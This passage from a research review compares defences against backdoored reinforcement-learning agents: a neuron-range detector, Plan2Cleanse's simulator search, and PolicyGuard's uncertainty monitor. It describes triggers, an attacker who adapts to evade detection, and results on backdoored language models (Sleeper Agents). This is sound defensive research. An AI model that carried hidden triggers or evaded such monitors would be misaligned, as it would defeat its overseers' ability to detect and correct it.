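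Vyas and colleagues propose monitoring the policy network instead. Their detector records each neuron's normal range over 10,000 clean episodes, then raises an alarm if too many neurons leave their ranges. They tested it in a small grid world where the agent has to get past a wall of lava. The trigger was a set of extra lava squares that formed a cross with the wall, and it made the backdoored agent walk into the lava. The best of 720 combinations of range and alarm threshold caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and gave false alarms in 3% of those without it. Most of the nine ranges had an AUC above 0.95, so good detection doesn't depend on choosing one particular range.

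The experiment doesn't show that the detector responds specifically to backdoors, because Vyas and colleagues don't report how a clean agent's neurons respond to the same cross. If those neurons also left their normal ranges, the detector would be reacting to an unusual sight. It might still stop an attack, but it would also flag harmless novelties. The detector and the projection also ran in different environments, so their results can't be compared directly.

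### Plan2Cleanse: searching through a simulator

Plan2Cleanse simulates opponents' moves to find a backdoor trigger. It searches for moves that make the agent fail rather than moves that look strange, so in a game between robots it could in principle find a trigger that looks like ordinary play. Chen and colleagues use it in two-player robot games, a simulated mobile network and Atari, but not in cooperative teams.

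Robots can make infinitely many slightly different moves, so the search can't try them all. It sometimes picks a new move at random from the whole range, and otherwise picks one from the region closest to the most damaging move found so far. This concentrates the search on promising moves while still sampling the rest of the range.

The table gives the share of searches that found a trigger within 1,000 episodes. In the mobile network, the attacker controls one user's device and sends signals that make the network's controller misbehave. The rows differ in how readily the controller responds to the trigger.

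| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, responds readily | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, responds moderately | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, rarely responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean agents. Its advantage over PolicyCleanse depends partly on the budget, since the PolicyCleanse paper had reported about 80% success for humanoids after 3,000 episodes. In the ant race, PolicyCleanse barely beat random search, so that game provides little evidence about the quality of its search.

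The results for countering triggers are more mixed. In the humanoid race, agents protected by Plan2Cleanse won 53.3% of matches when the opponent used the trigger, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse and 34.7% without a defence. In the ant race, PolicyCleanse did better, at 40.3% compared with 31.3% for Plan2Cleanse.

The humanoid result also exceeds the clean agent's 47.0%. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that replanning stabilises the robot as well as removing the backdoor's effect. But replanning gives the agent access to a simulator, which would probably improve a clean agent too. They don't test a clean agent with replanning, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from countering the backdoor. Replanning also takes a lot of computation, at about 2,000 simulated steps for each replaced action.

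In Atari, Plan2Cleanse divides the screen into 49 squares and fills in one at a time. If the agent's action changes repeatedly when the same square is filled in, that square probably contains the trigger. The table gives scores with the trigger present. Pong episodes ended after one point and Breakout episodes after 550 steps, so the scores aren't comparable with those in *BehaviorGuard*.

| Defence | Pong | Breakout |
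| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.03 | 16.3 |
| Neural Cleanse | −0.04 | 6.5 |
| BIRD | 0.96 | 19.9 |
| Subspace projection | 0.97 | 21.5 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.95 | 20.5 |
| None, without the trigger | 1.00 | 22.9 |

SHINE is missing because Chen and colleagues couldn't reproduce its published results, even with the official code and advice from its first author. SHINE may still work, and *BehaviorGuard* reports strong results for it. But the failed reproduction makes it a less dependable baseline, because a new defence may look better or worse depending on how well its developers got SHINE to run.

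### PolicyGuard: flagging unfamiliar steps

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) detects triggers without a simulator or access to the network's weights. It records 20,000 episodes of the suspect agent in a clean environment, then fits a Gaussian process to predict an episode's final reward from the agent's observations and actions. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. This uncertainty rises when behaviour differs from the recordings, so PolicyGuard treats uncertain steps as suspicious.

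The model needs a complete episode, but a defender has to judge each step before the episode ends. PolicyGuard therefore joins the episode so far to the endings of many recorded episodes, calculates the uncertainty at the current step for each combination, and averages the middle half of the results.

The tests covered three Atari games with patch triggers and four two-player games with BackdooRL. Guo and Huang also tried "hard-coded" backdoors, in which a program checks for the trigger and switches to a separate bad policy. BackdooRL avoids such a switch, although a user who can only query the agent cannot see one. The table gives AUCs, for which 0.5 is chance.

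| Defence | Patch, learned | Patch, hard-coded | Opponent's moves, learned | Opponent's moves, hard-coded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse (B3D, a black-box version, for hard-coded) | 0.714 | 0.500 | | |
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 | | |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | 0.476 | | |
| PolicyCleanse | | | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.878 |

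STRIP was the best detector of learned patches but no better than chance at detecting hard-coded ones. SCALE-UP, which checks whether an output stays the same when the pixel values are multiplied, also failed on hard-coded patches. This is probably because both methods alter the image, and a program that checks for an exact match won't respond to a blended or brightened patch, though a neural network may. SHINE and PolicyGuard analyse the agent's behaviour, so they depend little on how the attacker built the backdoor.

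An AUC of about 0.86 may be too low for a monitor that runs at every step. Against Adversarial Inception in Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps and gave false alarms on 10% of the others. If 1% of steps contained the trigger, only about 7% of alarms would be genuine. The defender would also need another method to choose a safe action, because PolicyGuard only detects triggered steps.

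Guo and Huang tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it, which the BehaviorGuard paper did not do. This attacker chose bad actions close enough to the agent's normal ones to keep the model's uncertainty low. The backdoor took hold only when more than 40% of the training data was poisoned, and by then the agent played worse without the trigger and its triggered steps looked suspicious again. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one way of adapting the attack, in two games.

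### How often researchers test adversarial training

The table lists 17 works on backdoored reinforcement learners, followed by two on language models for contrast. "Not tested" means the researchers did not run adversarial training, so the label is not evidence that the defence would fail.

| Work | Setting | Defences tested | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrojDRL | Single agent | Activation clustering, Neural Cleanse | Not tested |
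| BadRL | Single agent | Neural Cleanse, subspace projection | Not tested |
| SleeperNets | Single agent | None | Not tested |
| Adversarial Inception | Single agent | Subspace projection | Not tested |
| Floor patch for a real robot | Single agent | None | Not tested |
| CS-GBA | Single agent, stored data | None beyond the learners' own caution | Not tested |
| UBA-ORL | Single agent, stored data | None | Not tested |
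| Vyas and colleagues | Single agent | Subspace projection, activation detector | Not tested |
| BackdooRL | Competitive | Fine-tuning | Not tested |
| SCAB | Competitive | Fine-tuning | Not tested |
| PolicyCleanse, by Guo and colleagues | Competitive | Fine-tuning, PolicyCleanse | Not tested |
| Yu and colleagues' 2024 attack | Cooperative | None | Not tested |
| BLAST | Cooperative | Activation clustering, spectral signatures, BIRD | Not tested |
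| Co-Trojan | Agents that share policies | None | Not tested |
| *BehaviorGuard* | All three | Retraining, Neural Cleanse, STRIP, FeatureRE, subspace projection, BIRD, SHINE, BehaviorGuard | Not tested |
| Plan2Cleanse, by Chen and colleagues | Single agent, competitive | Neural Cleanse, subspace projection, BIRD, PolicyCleanse, Plan2Cleanse | Not tested |
| PolicyGuard, by Guo and Huang | Single agent, competitive | Neural Cleanse, STRIP, SCALE-UP, PolicyCleanse, SHINE, PolicyGuard | Not tested |
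| *Sleeper Agents* | Language model | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, adversarial training | Failed on the real trigger |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Language model | Preference training, with and without latent attacks | Latent version made triggered answers much safer |

None of the table's 17 works on reinforcement learners tests adversarial training, and six test no defence. Of the other 11, five test Neural Cleanse, five test subspace projection, and four test fine-tuning or retraining. These are the closest thing to standard baselines for backdoored agents. The table is a selection and leaves out MARNet's, BIRD's and SHINE's own experiments, among others, so it can't show that nobody has tried adversarial training.

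The evidence counts against a general claim that adversarial training is a common baseline for attacks on learning agents. The claim fits test-time attacks, where new defences often include adversarial training in their comparisons. A paper that calls it the usual baseline for backdoors would need to cite tests against backdoors, and success against noisy observations or hostile opponents wouldn't be a substitute.

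In *BIRD*, Chen and colleagues give one reason for the gap, writing that robust training methods for test-time attacks "cannot be directly applied" to backdoors because the attacks work differently. Another reason may be the resources required, since many of these defences are meant for users who lack the resources to train a policy. But neither reason rules out a test. *BehaviorGuard* already includes retraining with PPO, which its developers could repeat with an adversary that alters observations or controls the opponent. Comparing the two would show whether the adversary helps remove the backdoor or ordinary retraining works just as well.
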